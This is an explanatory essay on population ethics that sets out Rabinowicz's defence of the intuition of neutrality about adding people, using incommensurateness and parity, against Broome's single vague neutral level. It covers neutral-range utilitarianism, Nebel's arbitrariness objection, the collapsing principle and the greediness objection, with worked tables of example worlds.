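# Rabinowicz's defence of neutrality about adding people: incommensurateness, parity and vagueness

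## What is the intuition of neutrality, and why can "neutral" not mean "equally good"?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will live, and how well. One of its basic questions is whether adding a person makes the world better. Suppose a couple have a child whose life goes tolerably well, and nobody else gains or loses by it. Many people are inclined to say that the child's existence makes the world neither better nor worse. The Oxford philosopher John Broome named this answer the intuition of neutrality, and in *Weighing Lives* (2004) he concluded, with some regret, that it must be rejected. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, tried to defend it. He proposed that the world with the extra person and the world without her are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better than the other and they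 are not equally good either.

### The slogan and its limits

The usual slogan comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Narveson later said he had been making this point since 1967, when he argued that even utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should promote happiness, does not commit anyone to making happy people.

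In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) sets out two of Narveson's arguments. The first starts from the premise that one history of the world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, because then not existing would have been worse for her, and a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing. The second is that if we owe our duties to particular people, we cannot owe anyone a duty to create her, since if we did not create her, there would be no one we had failed.

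Rabinowicz defends the intuition without relying on the argument about existence, which has traditionally been used to support it. He thinks a life can be better for someone than never existing, provided that she exists to stand in that relation, but it does not follow that she would have been worse off had she never lived.

The intuition also influences public policy. Safer roads save young people, who go on to have children and later descendants. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, remarks that economists who estimate the value of road safety routinely leave those descendants out, although their wellbeing will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which evaluates treatments for the health service, puts a value on extending a patient's life, but Broome points out in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that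 it put none on the lives of the resulting children when it assessed IVF. Overcrowding does not seem to explain this habit. Each newcomer uses resources that others could have had, but so do people already alive, and nobody infers that we should stop keeping them alive.

Broome understands the intuition as a claim about the goodness of worlds. If two worlds differ only in that one has an extra person, neither is better than the other. This differs from a claim about what anyone ought to do. In 1996 Broome argued that a couple who choose to stay childless do nothing wrong, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make the world less good than it might have been, and that the child's life would therefore have added no value. The second claim is open to doubt, and by 2005 Broome himself allowed that a couple might be able to improve the world by having a child and still have no responsibility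 to do so. The case therefore supports a view about obligation at least as well as it supports a view about value. Rabinowicz follows Broome in setting obligation aside.

Almost nobody holds the intuition without limits. Adding a person whose life is full of suffering makes the world worse. Some people also think that adding a person with an outstandingly good life makes it better, though others, perhaps including Narveson, would set no upper limit. Broome's "neutral range" is the range of wellbeing levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The intuition of neutrality requires this range to contain more than one level.

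In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome observes that many people who find neutrality attractive also think human extinction would be very bad. These intuitions conflict because extinction would be an extreme reduction in the number of people who ever live. Broome takes the conflict as a reason to examine the intuition of neutrality before relying on it.

### Good for a person, good for the world

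To examine the intuition, we need a way to measure how well lives go. Broome assumes a common interval scale, like the Celsius scale for temperature, on which we can compare differences between levels but not ratios of levels. If four lives stand at 10, 6, 5 and 3, the gap between the lives at 10 and 6 is twice the gap between the lives at 5 and 3. But we can't say that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, because the zero point is arbitrary.

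Rabinowicz sets the zero at the level where a life is exactly as good for the person who lives it as never existing. For most of his paper, he assumes that there is only one such level and that it is the same for everybody. Broome prefers to avoid comparing a life with its absence. In 1996 he instead set the zero at a life without any experiences, lived in a coma from beginning to end.

Given where Rabinowicz sets zero, a life at level 2 is good for the person who lives it. The intuition of neutrality depends on distinguishing this from whether the life makes the world better. Someone can think that Cain is lucky to be alive and that his life is good for him, while denying that the world would have been worse without him.

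The neutral range cannot extend below 0, since adding a life that is worse for its owner than never existing surely makes the world worse. If the range started above 0, adding some lives that are good for the people living them would make the world worse, so Rabinowicz sees strong reason to start it at exactly 0. We can take the range to run from 0 to 4.

### Three worlds

Philosophers call it mere addition when new people come into existence and everyone else's wellbeing stays the same. Here are two mere additions to a small world. The dash means Cain never exists.

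| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B+ | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The natural way to hear "neither better nor worse" is as "equally good". Broome's argument against hearing it that way is short:

1. Levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. This is the intuition of neutrality at work, since it allows several neutral levels.
2. If "neutral" means "equally good", then A and B are equally good, and so are A and B+.
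3. Equal goodness is transitive: things equally as good as the same thing are equally as good as each other. So B and B+ are equally good.
4. B+ is better than B. It is better for Cain and no worse for Adam or Eve.
5. One world cannot be both better than another and equally as good as it. The assumptions contradict each other.

Step 4 rests on what Broome calls the principle of personal good: if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is the better world. The restriction to the same people matters. If, as Rabinowicz supposes, a life at level 3 is better for Cain than never existing, an unrestricted principle would also make B+ better than A, which would rule out the intuition of neutrality from the start. Rabinowicz credits this observation to Krister Bykvist. With the restriction, the principle is very hard to deny here,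 because Cain gains two units of wellbeing and nobody is worse off.

One might instead give up transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that different considerations may bear on different comparisons, so that A might be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. In his half of the symposium *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994), Broome replies that betterness is the comparative of a property, goodness, and that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. If one thing has at least as much goodness as a second, and the second has at least as much as a third, then the first has at least as much as the third. A person's judgements of betterness may be circular, but then they cannot all be correct. The same reasoning applies to equal goodness, the relation that step 3 needs.

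That leaves the equation of "neutral" with "equally good", and there is independent reason to think it was a poor rendering from the start. Most people who find neutrality intuitive know what to say about a couple who face these three options. It does not matter whether they have Cain, but if they do, they should make him as well off as they can. So they may choose A or B+ but should not choose B. This advice is coherent, and it becomes contradictory only if it is restated as the claim that A and B are equally good and that A and B+ are equally good.

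Broome later called the equality version the strong intuition of neutrality, and he regards it as false. This argument does not count against the weak intuition, that adding the person is neither better nor worse.

The intuition that there are several neutral levels can survive only if betterness is incomplete, as Broome argued in 1996. If Adam and Eve are held fixed and Cain's level varies, it is implausible that adding him is worse at every level, however high, or better at every level, however low. Suppose too that betterness is complete, so that of any two worlds either one is better or they are equally good. Then, Broome argues, there must be a level at which adding Cain is exactly as good as not adding him, and the three-world argument shows that there cannot be two. (The proof also needs the unstated assumption that the value of the world does not jump from worse to better as Cain's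 level rises.) Broome thought at the time that a single neutral level clashed so badly with intuition that completeness was the assumption to reject.

### Incommensurateness

Rejecting completeness means accepting that two things can be incommensurate, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. If "neutral" means incommensurate, A is incommensurate with both B and B+. The argument then fails at step 3, because incommensurateness, unlike equal goodness, is not transitive. The two comparisons with A don't settle how B compares with B+, so B+ can be better than B, as the principle of personal good implies.

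The same pattern appears in cases that have nothing to do with population. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's comparison of great artists. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo, it seems, was the better artist. A Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another requiem and a couple of operas would be a better artist than the actual Mozart. If the actual Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, this improved Mozart would also have to be better than Michelangelo, since whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than both. Yet a few more works do not seem enough to settle that comparison. So the two artists were not equally good, and if neither was better, they are incommensurate. This is the small-improvement argument, with Michelangelo as A, the actual Mozart as B and the improved Mozart as B+.

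Rabinowicz accepts that the argument is compelling in the abstract but harder to apply to real cases. What looks like incommensurateness between the artists may only be our ignorance of who was better. It may also be vague whether the improved Mozart is better than Michelangelo. The argument needs the claim that he is not better, but that claim would then not be definitely true, and the actual Mozart and Michelangelo might be commensurate. The same doubt applies to worlds that differ by one added person. Perhaps it is never definitely true that B+ is not better than A, but only unclear whether it is. Broome built his own theory on that possibility.

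### Broome's single, vague neutral level

Broome holds that there is just one neutral level, written ν. Adding a person at ν leaves the world exactly as good as before, while adding someone above it makes the world better and adding someone below it makes the world worse. To find the value of a world, subtract ν from each person's wellbeing and add up the results:

Value of a world = (w₁ − ν) + (w₂ − ν) + … + (wₙ − ν),

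where w₁ to wₙ are the wellbeing levels of the n people who ever live in it. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson had already defended this formula under the name critical-level utilitarianism. Broome's addition is that ν is vague. Only one level is neutral, but it is indeterminate which.

He understands vagueness in terms of sharpenings, the admissible ways of making a vague word precise. A claim is determinate if it is true on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. In Broome's theory each candidate for ν gives one sharpening of "better". If the candidates run from 0 to 4, three of them rank the worlds as follows:

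| Neutral level ν | Value of A | Value of B | Value of B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

B+ is two units better than B whatever ν is, so it is determinately better, as the principle of personal good requires. B+ is better than A on sharpenings where ν is below 3, worse where ν is above 3, and equally good where ν is exactly 3, so it is indeterminate whether adding Cain at level 3 improves the world.

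Broome's vagueness view differs from the incommensurate reading, although Cullity's review of *Weighing Lives* lists vagueness alongside equality and incommensurateness as a way of accounting for a broad neutral range. On every sharpening, either one of A and B+ is better or they are equally good, so they are commensurate. No sharpening makes levels 1 and 3 both neutral, so the claim that there are several neutral levels, which is the intuition itself, is determinately false. Broome can still explain why we find it so hard to say whether an ordinary life adds value to the world.

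He has been firmer about this in some works than in others. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* he grants that a correct theory of the value of population may well include incommensurateness. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he argues that any incommensurateness in betterness comes from vagueness.

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome raised three objections to reading neutrality as incommensurateness. First, he argued that this reading is ad hoc, because quite different values clash in the standard examples, such as Jean-Paul Sartre's student who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, whereas B merely contains more of whatever value people have than A does. Second, he argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurateness, because the edge of a neutral range would surely be vague, and he believed that a vague edge leaves no level determinately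 inside the range. Third, and most seriously in his view, such neutrality is greedy, because adding Cain can cancel an accompanying gain or loss to Adam or Eve, making the whole change neither better nor worse.

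## What could make adding a life incommensurate with not adding it?

Broome's first objection was that a mere addition involves no clash of values like the one Sartre's student faces. The student's choice is hard because there is no exact rate at which to trade his mother's needs against his country's. Broome wrote that the appeal to incommensurateness "seems a fudge" without some explanation of why A and B should be incommensurate.

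Rabinowicz replies that incommensurateness does not need a clash of values. His argument starts from an account of what it is for one thing to be better than another.

### Required and permissible preferences

According to the fitting-attitudes analysis, a thing is valuable if and only if it is fitting to favour it. The idea goes back to Henry Sidgwick and Franz Brentano, and Thomas Scanlon has defended a recent version. When we compare two things, the relevant attitude is preference. One thing is better than another if and only if we are required to prefer it, and two things are equally good if and only if we are required to be indifferent between them. Preferring a thing cannot consist in judging it better, because the analysis would then be circular.

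Attitudes can also be merely permissible, which means that we are not required to avoid them. Joshua Gert pointed out in 2004 that distinguishing required from permissible attitudes allows for more value relations than the usual three. For some pairs of things, it may be permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second, though not both at once. Rabinowicz says that such things are on a par.

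Rabinowicz takes the word "parity" from Chang, who uses it for a fourth way in which two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her examples, as he describes them in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, are things that realise the same value in importantly different ways, like the music of Mozart and the sculpture of Michelangelo. He defines parity using only preference and permission. His definition therefore does not exclude a pair of worlds that differ only in how many people they contain, as his argument against Broome requires.

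Rabinowicz combines these definitions in what he calls the intersection model, which compares things using all the permissible preference orderings of them. One thing is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two things are equally good if every ordering ranks them equally, and they are on a par if some orderings favour one and some favour the other. Things on a par are therefore incommensurate. But an ordering may also have gaps, where a person neither prefers one thing to the other nor is indifferent. If every permissible ordering had a gap at the same pair, the two things would be incommensurate without being on a par.

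This implies some properties that the argument about worlds took for granted. Betterness is transitive because each permissible ordering is transitive, so if they all place x above y and y above z, they all place x above z. And if x and y are equally good, anything better than x must also be better than y, which is the principle behind the small-improvement argument. Parity is not transitive, because people may permissibly disagree about A and B, and about A and B+, while all of them prefer B+ to B.

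### Neutral-range utilitarianism

To apply the model to population, we need to know which orderings of worlds are permissible. Rabinowicz doubts that any theory of population can fit all our intuitions, but for the sake of argument he works with one as close to Broome's as possible, which he calls neutral-range utilitarianism. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had proposed a formally identical theory in *Quasi-Orderings and Population Ethics* (1996), but did not interpret it in terms of permissible preferences.

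If the neutral range runs from 0 to 4, we can rank worlds using any level w in that range in place of ν in Broome's formula, so that a world's value is its total wellbeing minus w for each person. Each choice of w gives a complete ordering of worlds, and each of these orderings is permissible. In the three worlds from earlier, Cain is absent from A, at level 1 in B and at level 3 in B+, so B exceeds A by 1 − w, and B+ exceeds A by 3 − w. Someone who ranks worlds with w = 2 therefore prefers B+ to A, but A to B. B+ exceeds B by 2 whatever w is.

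Rabinowicz thinks more cautious preferences should be permissible too. A cautious person considers an interval of levels within the neutral range, and prefers one world to another only if it has the higher sum at every level in that interval. Suppose she uses the levels from 0 to 2. B's sum is one unit higher than A's at w = 0 and one unit lower at w = 2, so she has no preference between them. But B+'s sum is at least one unit higher than A's at all these levels, so she prefers B+ to A.

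The cautious person's lack of preference between A and B differs from indifference. If we raise Adam's wellbeing in A from 3 to 3.5, someone who was indifferent would now prefer A. The cautious person still has no preference, because B exceeds the improved A by 0.5 − w, which is positive at w = 0 and negative at w = 2.

Five of the permissible orderings compare as follows:

| Levels used | Between A and B | Between A and B+ | Between B and B+ |
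|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | prefers B | prefers B+ | prefers B+ |
| 2 | prefers A | prefers B+ | prefers B+ |
| 3.5 | prefers A | prefers A | prefers B+ |
| 0 to 2 | no preference | prefers B+ | prefers B+ |
| 0 to 4 | no preference | no preference | prefers B+ |

Everyone prefers B+ to B, so B+ is better. People can permissibly disagree about whether to add Cain at level 1, and also about whether to add him at level 3, so A is on a par with both B and B+. Allowing cautious preferences doesn't change which worlds are better, because one world is preferred to another on every stretch of the range exactly when it is preferred at every single level.

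If two worlds contain the same number of people, w cancels out and the one with more total wellbeing is better. If one world has k more people than the other, the comparison depends on the larger world's total wellbeing minus the smaller world's, divided by k. With a neutral range from 0 to 4, the larger world is better if this figure is above 4, worse if it is below 0, and incommensurate with the smaller world otherwise. Worlds of different sizes are never equally good, because the difference between their sums changes with w and so cannot be zero throughout the range.

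At the ends of the range, the two worlds are still incommensurate but, strictly speaking, not on a par. If Cain would live at exactly 4, someone using w = 4 is indifferent about adding him and anyone using a lower level prefers to add him, so nobody may prefer his absence.

Broome treats the different levels as sharpenings of "better", whereas Rabinowicz treats them as different preferences that people may have. On Rabinowicz's reading, the claim that B+ is better than A is false, not indeterminate.

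### Does permissibility explain incommensurateness?

Rabinowicz concludes that he has answered Broome. Mere additions are incommensurate because different preferences about them are permissible, and we can explain this without appealing to a conflict of values.

But Rabinowicz builds the class of permissible orderings by taking the neutral range "as given". On the fitting-attitudes analysis, calling a level neutral already means that we are not required to prefer either adding a life at that level or not adding it. The construction therefore assumes much of what Broome wanted explained. It does show that neutrality is coherent, and it extends the idea to worlds that differ by more than a mere addition. It doesn't explain why a threshold of 1 or 3 is permissible but one of −3 or 40 is not.

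Jacob Nebel makes this complaint at length in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015). He calls Rabinowicz's appeal to different choices within the neutral range "a merely formal point", since it does not explain what makes the choices permissible. Usually, when we may prefer either of two outcomes, we have some reason to prefer each and neither set of reasons outweighs the other. Cain's wellbeing looks like a reason to prefer B+ to A, but it is hard to see what reason there could be to prefer A, as nobody is better off in it.

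Nebel proposes a tradeoff constraint on parity, under which two things are on a par only if each is in some way better than the other. The options facing Sartre's student easily meet this constraint. A defender of the neutral range might try to meet it by treating each level w as a separate respect in which worlds can be good. Nebel finds this ad hoc, remarking that being a better president according to some pundit is not a way of being a better president.

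A conflict between total wellbeing and equality could make adding a life incommensurate with not adding it, but that explanation would belong to a different theory from neutral-range utilitarianism. Adding Cain at a low level raises total wellbeing but makes the world less equal, so the two values would conflict. But if Adam and Eve both live at level 3 and we add Cain at level 3, we create no inequality, and neutral-range utilitarianism still makes the two worlds incommensurate.

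Derek Parfit objected to Nebel that two things can be on a par simply because they are good in different ways. Einstein and Bach were geniuses of such different kinds that neither was greater, and perhaps we need not find a respect in which each surpassed the other. Nebel allows that this might be right, and he also grants that comparisons on a single dimension can be imprecise. If wellbeing depended only on money, it might be imprecise how much better it is to have a larger sum, but it would still be better. So imprecision alone is not enough for parity, and we still need to identify the different ways in which A and B+ are good.

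Adding a life might be incommensurate with not adding it because the two outcomes are good for different people. Nebel tests this idea with a pair of worlds, which we can adapt by giving Cain a possible brother, Abel. Only Cain exists in one world and only Abel in the other, each at level 4. If these worlds were on a par, we should expect that slightly improving Abel's life would not make his world better than Cain's. But it seems clear that a world with Abel at level 5 is better than a world with Cain at level 4. The original two worlds were therefore equally good.

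This case also counts against a reply Rabinowicz might have given, that a preference can be permissible without any reason in its favour, as long as nothing forbids it. There is no reason to prefer Cain's existence to Abel's, or Abel's to Cain's. Yet neutral-range utilitarianism gives the two worlds the same sum at every w, so it requires us to be indifferent between them. A mere lack of reasons does not make a preference permissible here, and Rabinowicz would need to explain why it does when the number of people changes.

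Parfit once suggested that numbers themselves matter in this way. Each additional person creates a margin of imprecision, and unless her life is good enough, its value falls within that margin. Nebel objects that the value of a slightly bad life should then fall within the margin too. A world containing two people at −1 is plainly worse than a world containing only one of them, but if adding people always created such a margin, it might not be. One could reply that the badness of any bad life is enough to overcome the margin, but this would leave unexplained why the goodness of any good life isn't enough as well. Parfit dropped the suggestion, partly in response to these arguments.

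Anyone who starts the neutral range at 0 will find it hard to explain what makes adding a life incommensurate with not adding it. One possible answer, close to Narveson's position, is that bad lives give us reasons not to create them, but good lives give us no reasons to create them. Many people find this plausible, but it does not fit a range that stops at 4, because if the goodness of a life gave us no reason to create it, no life would be good enough for its addition to improve the world.

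Nebel gives more credit to an idea that Rabinowicz raises near the end of his paper, mainly for other purposes. There may be a range of levels at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, rather than a single level at which it is exactly as good. The neutral range for the world might coincide with this personal neutral range. That would explain why adding some lives is neutral, provided we can explain why there is a personal neutral range. Nebel suggests that most lives contain both good and bad things and that no exact amount of happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Two psychologists, Fredrickson and Losada, once put the ratio that separates flourishing lives from languishing ones at 2.9013, which Nebel finds absurd. If several rates of exchange between happiness and suffering are permissible, a life may be worth living at some of them and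 not at others.

This explanation doesn't cover lives that contain nothing bad. Nebel imagines a lizard that feels mild pleasure for two minutes and then dies. It is hard to see why it should be permissible, for the lizard's own sake, to prefer that it had never lived. The boredom of its life doesn't explain this, since nonexistence is no more exciting. This version of the theory also creates a problem for anyone drawn to Narveson's slogan. It implies that adding someone whose life is good for her always makes the world better, so we are no longer neutral about making happy people.

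### Is it dogmatic to allow only one ranking?

Rabinowicz himself finds Broome's view "counter-intuitively dogmatic" because, given the fitting-attitudes analysis, a single neutral level implies that only one way of ranking worlds is permissible, although it is indeterminate which. Some of us prefer to add people once their wellbeing passes a certain point, others set that point higher or lower, and others have no exact point. He asks why several of these preferences could not be equally permissible.

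This is the nearest Rabinowicz comes to a positive reason for believing in the permissions that his model assumes, and it has some appeal. It seems that a person who would welcome new lives above level 1 and a person who would welcome them only above level 3 could both be reasonable. But Broome does not have to say that either is determinately mistaken, if 1 and 3 are both candidates for the neutral level. If he accepts the fitting-attitudes analysis, he has to deny only that both have permissible preferences. He could also reject the analysis, in which case his theory implies nothing about how many preferences are permissible.

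Neutral-range utilitarianism is fairly strict about what people may prefer. Suppose Adam and Eve could both live at level 3, or Adam could live at 1 and Eve at 5.5. The number of people is the same, so w cancels out, and on this view we must prefer the unequal world because its total is larger (6.5 rather than 6). Rabinowicz adopted the formula only for the sake of argument, so this is no objection to his general account of value. But if the variety of reasonable preferences is a reason to allow several thresholds, it seems to be a reason to allow some preference for equality too.

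### Parity as rough equality

The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash also uses parity to defend the neutral range, but he does not rely on the fitting-attitudes analysis. In *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality* (2007), a reply to Broome, he argued that parity may fit Broome's intuitions about neutrality at least as well as Broome's own theory of vagueness. A decade later, he compared his view with Rabinowicz's in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*.

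He begins with his own small-improvement case, an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one, and says the two are roughly equal. Formally, two things are on a par if they are incommensurate but still comparable, and he leaves "comparable" undefined. Because parity is an imprecise kind of equality, he expects it to be sensitive to large changes. Any significant improvement to one meal would make it better than the other, and any significant loss would make it worse. Rabinowicz's definition does not imply this, and he does not claim that things on a par are close in value.

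Qizilbash also says more than Rabinowicz about which lives are neutral. On his view, adding a person whose life is merely satisfactory is neutral, adding a flourishing person makes the world better, and adding a miserable one makes it worse. Rabinowicz leaves the location of the neutral range almost entirely open above 0.

But rough equality limits how wide the range can be. B is supposed to be on a par with A. If raising Cain from level 1 to level 3 is a significant improvement, B+ must then be better than A, and level 3 is not neutral. To keep both levels in the range, we must either say that the difference between them is insignificant, which Cain might dispute, or weaken the requirement. Qizilbash describes a weaker version, which requires only that some significant improvement would make one thing better than the other or some significant loss would make it worse. A range from 0 to 4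 passes this test, since raising Cain from 1 to 5 would make his existence an improvement on A. Qizilbash acknowledges that this weaker relation is no longer rough equality.

Nebel directs his arbitrariness argument at this view as well as at Rabinowicz's, and the example of the meals shows why. French and Italian cooking are good in different ways, so unsurprisingly we cannot rank every pair of dishes. But A and B+ contain the same kind of good, and calling Cain's life merely satisfactory does not yet explain why a world without it should be roughly as good as a world with it.

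## Do the objections from vagueness and greediness succeed?

Broome's other two objections would stand even if someone could explain why mere additions are incommensurate. One is about the edges of the neutral range, and the other is about additions that come with a gain or loss for someone else.

### A vague upper edge

Suppose the upper edge of the neutral range is vague, and that anywhere from 4 to 5 is an admissible place to put it. A sharp edge at 4 would be surprising, because adding a life at 4 would be neutral while adding one at 4.01 would make the world better. Let B++ be the world in which Adam is at 3, Eve at 4 and Cain at 4.5. If we put the edge at 4, Cain's life is above the range and B++ is better than A, the world without him. If we put it at 5, his life is inside the range and the two worlds are incommensurate. So it is indeterminate whether B++ is better than A, but determinate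 that A is not better than B++, because no admissible edge puts Cain's life below the range.

Broome thinks a comparison cannot be indeterminate in one direction only. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he proposed what he calls the collapsing principle. It covers every comparative, from "redder than" to "better than", and he writes "Fer than" to stand for any of them. According to the principle, whenever "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is not, x is in fact Fer than y.

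The collapsing principle is equivalent to a symmetry principle: if it is indeterminate whether x is Fer than y, it is also indeterminate whether y is Fer than x. To derive symmetry, suppose it is indeterminate whether x is Fer than y. Then y cannot be determinately Fer than x, since x would then be determinately not Fer than y. Nor can y be determinately not Fer than x, since the collapsing principle would then make x determinately Fer than y. So it must be indeterminate whether y is Fer than x.

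Symmetry leaves no level determinately neutral. If it is indeterminate whether B++ is better than A, then by symmetry it is also indeterminate whether A is better than B++, so A is better on at least one sharpening. On that sharpening A is also better than B+, where Cain is at 3, because B++ is better than B+ by the principle of personal good. So level 3 is not determinately neutral. The same is true of every other level below 4.5, and the levels from 4.5 to 5 were already borderline. Anyone who accepts symmetry must therefore accept either that the neutral range has a sharp edge or that no level determinately belongs to it. Rabinowicz points out that mere additions could still be indeterminately incommensurate, but a defender of neutrality will want to say that some levels are determinately neutral.

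Broome's main argument for the collapsing principle is that even a slight asymmetry is enough to make one thing Fer than another, just as the slightest tip of the scales means one object is heavier. His example is Canberra's suburbs, which are named after great Australians. Suppose the next suburb must be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one, and the candidates are Exe and Wye. Wye is determinately not the greater of the two, but it is indeterminate whether Exe is. The suburb should clearly go to Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be the greater Australian.

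A weaker claim would explain the verdict just as well. If Exe is greater on some sharpenings and Wye is greater on none, then choosing Exe is acceptable on every sharpening, while choosing Wye is wrong on some. This is enough reason to choose Exe, even if he is not determinately greater.

### Alf, Beth and the eleventh man

Erik Carlson published a counterexample to the principle in 2004. In it, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has rhetorical skills that Beth lacks. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. If so, it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, but determinate that Beth is not better than Alf.

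According to Rabinowicz, Carlson's paper reached Broome as *Weighing Lives* was going to press, and Broome added a footnote acknowledging the strength of the criticism. In his 2009 *Reply to Rabinowicz*, however, Broome doubted that it could be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value, and said that Carlson had assumed this without demonstrating it. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), calls this "a strategy of intransigence" and offers a counterexample in which it is clear which features are relevant.

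Elson defines one set of men as "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Take three sets:

- The first contains ten tall men.
- The second contains ten tall men and an eleventh man who is borderline tall.
- The third contains eleven tall men.

It is false that the first set is settaller than the second, and not false that the second is settaller than the first. By the collapsing principle, the second set is therefore settaller, so the eleventh man is tall. But by the same reasoning, the third set is settaller than the second, so the eleventh man is not tall. Elson concludes that the principle is false if there are borderline cases and empty if there are none.

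Another of Elson's examples persuaded Broome to concede in 2021 that the collapsing principle is not true in every case. When planning a holiday, Elson prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but does not otherwise care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is not large, so it is indeterminate whether France is a better destination for him than Ireland, but determinate that Ireland is not better than France. Broome thinks this preference is highly contrived and that the principle may well hold in common cases. But a principle with exceptions cannot show that a vague neutral range is impossible unless we have reason to think that mere additions are not among them.

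Carlson, and later Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, considered a weaker principle that these examples do not refute, on which x need only be determinately either Fer than y or equally F. Alf and France both satisfy it. B++ does not, because on some sharpenings it is incommensurate with A. The weaker principle would therefore still rule out a neutral range with a vague edge.

Rabinowicz had noticed that Carlson's examples leave room for this principle. In them, it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or equally good, but Rabinowicz needed a case in which it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or incommensurate with it. He offered mere addition as such a case. A and B++ differ only in Cain's existence at 4.5, which determinately does not make the world worse and may or may not make it better. This will not persuade someone who accepts the weaker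 principle, since the dispute is about whether mere additions can have this structure. But the weaker principle needs support of its own, and Broome says he sees "no independent attraction" in it.

### A vague set of permissible preferences

If the neutral range has a vague edge, then on Rabinowicz's account it is vague which preferences are permissible. He illustrates this with five ways of ranking three worlds, which we can reproduce with A, B+ and B++ by choosing different thresholds:

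| Threshold w | Ranking, from most to least preferred | Permissible if the edge is at 4? | Permissible if the edge is at 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B++, B+, A | yes | yes |
| 3 | B++, then A and B+ equally | yes | yes |
| 3.5 | B++, A, B+ | yes | yes |
| 4.5 | A and B++ equally, then B+ | no | yes |
| 4.8 | A, B++, B+ | no | yes |

If the edge is at 4, we are required to prefer B++ to A. If it is at 5, someone may use a threshold of 4.8 and prefer A, so the two worlds are on a par. It is therefore indeterminate whether B++ is better than A. But thresholds of 2 and 3.5 are permissible on both sharpenings, and they yield different rankings of A and B+, so those two worlds are determinately on a par.

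Rabinowicz distinguishes this from a case in which someone's preferences are vague. It might be permissible to be in a state of mind where it is indeterminate whether one prefers B++ to A. But if this state is definitely permissible, the comparison of the worlds' value is not vague.

The model violates symmetry, so Broome could reject it if he had a good argument for symmetry. Without one, we have no reason to think that a neutral range must have sharp edges.

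### Broome's later case for vagueness

Broome's 2021 chapter relies less on the collapsing principle and defines incommensurateness differently. Two things are incommensurate if neither is *definitely* better and they are not *definitely* equally good. This definition includes borderline cases, which Broome calls "soft" incommensurateness. Incommensurateness is "hard" when it is definite that neither thing is better and that they are not equally good, as Rabinowicz holds of A and B+. When Broome concludes that incommensurateness is vagueness, he means that betterness has no hard incommensurateness. His own theory makes A and B+ incommensurate on the new definition, but this does not restore the intuition of neutrality, because there is still only one neutral level.

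Broome gives two formal arguments, and calls both inconclusive. The first is what remains of the collapsing principle. The second is that incommensurateness seems to come in degrees. As Cain's level rises from 1 to 3, his existence seems to come closer to improving on A. Vagueness can account for this, because B+ is better than A on more sharpenings than B is. If the incommensurateness is hard, B and B+ are both definitely not better than A, and the difference between them seems to disappear. Broome allows that a theory with hard incommensurateness could account for degrees in some other way. Rabinowicz's model offers an obvious one, since B+ is preferable to A at every threshold where B is, and also at thresholds between 1 and 3, where B is not.

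Broome puts more weight on a puzzle about choice. Suppose Sartre's student can stay with his mother or leave for Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. The next day the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. If staying is incommensurate with leaving by either route, neither choice seems wrong, yet he ends up with something definitely worse than he could have had.

If the incommensurateness is only vagueness, then on every sharpening either leaving safely was better than staying or staying was better than leaving dangerously. So it is determinate that one of the student's choices was wrong, although it may be indeterminate which. Rabinowicz can say that the choices reveal a cycle of preferences, which is impermissible. Broome replies that the student may simply have changed his mind overnight, which need not be wrong.

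This argument will persuade only people who think the student must have done something wrong, and Broome himself suggested in 2001 that the student need not have. Even if vagueness does give the better account of such choices, that is a reason to prefer Broome's theory and does not show that a neutral range with vague edges is incoherent.

### How an addition can cancel a loss

Broome's most serious objection does not depend on vagueness. Rabinowicz sets it out with four worlds, in which levels 1 and 3 are both determinately neutral:

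| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cain | – | 1 | 3 | – |

In C, Cain exists at a neutral level and Eve is worse off than in A. C is not worse than A, although we might expect it to be.

C is better than B, because Cain gains two units while Eve loses only one, and wellbeing is more equal. So if A were at least as good as C, it would be better than B. But A and B are incommensurate, since they differ only by the addition of Cain at level 1. Therefore A is not at least as good as C.

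A is better than D, because Eve is better off and Adam is no worse off. If C were better than A, it would therefore be better than D. But C and D are also incommensurate, since they differ only by the addition of Cain at level 3. So C is not better than A either, and the two worlds are incommensurate.

Neutral-range utilitarianism gives the same result. A's value is 7 − 2w and C's is 9 − 3w, so C exceeds A by 2 − w. Someone prefers C if their threshold w is below 2 and A if it is above 2. Both preferences are permissible, so the worlds are on a par.

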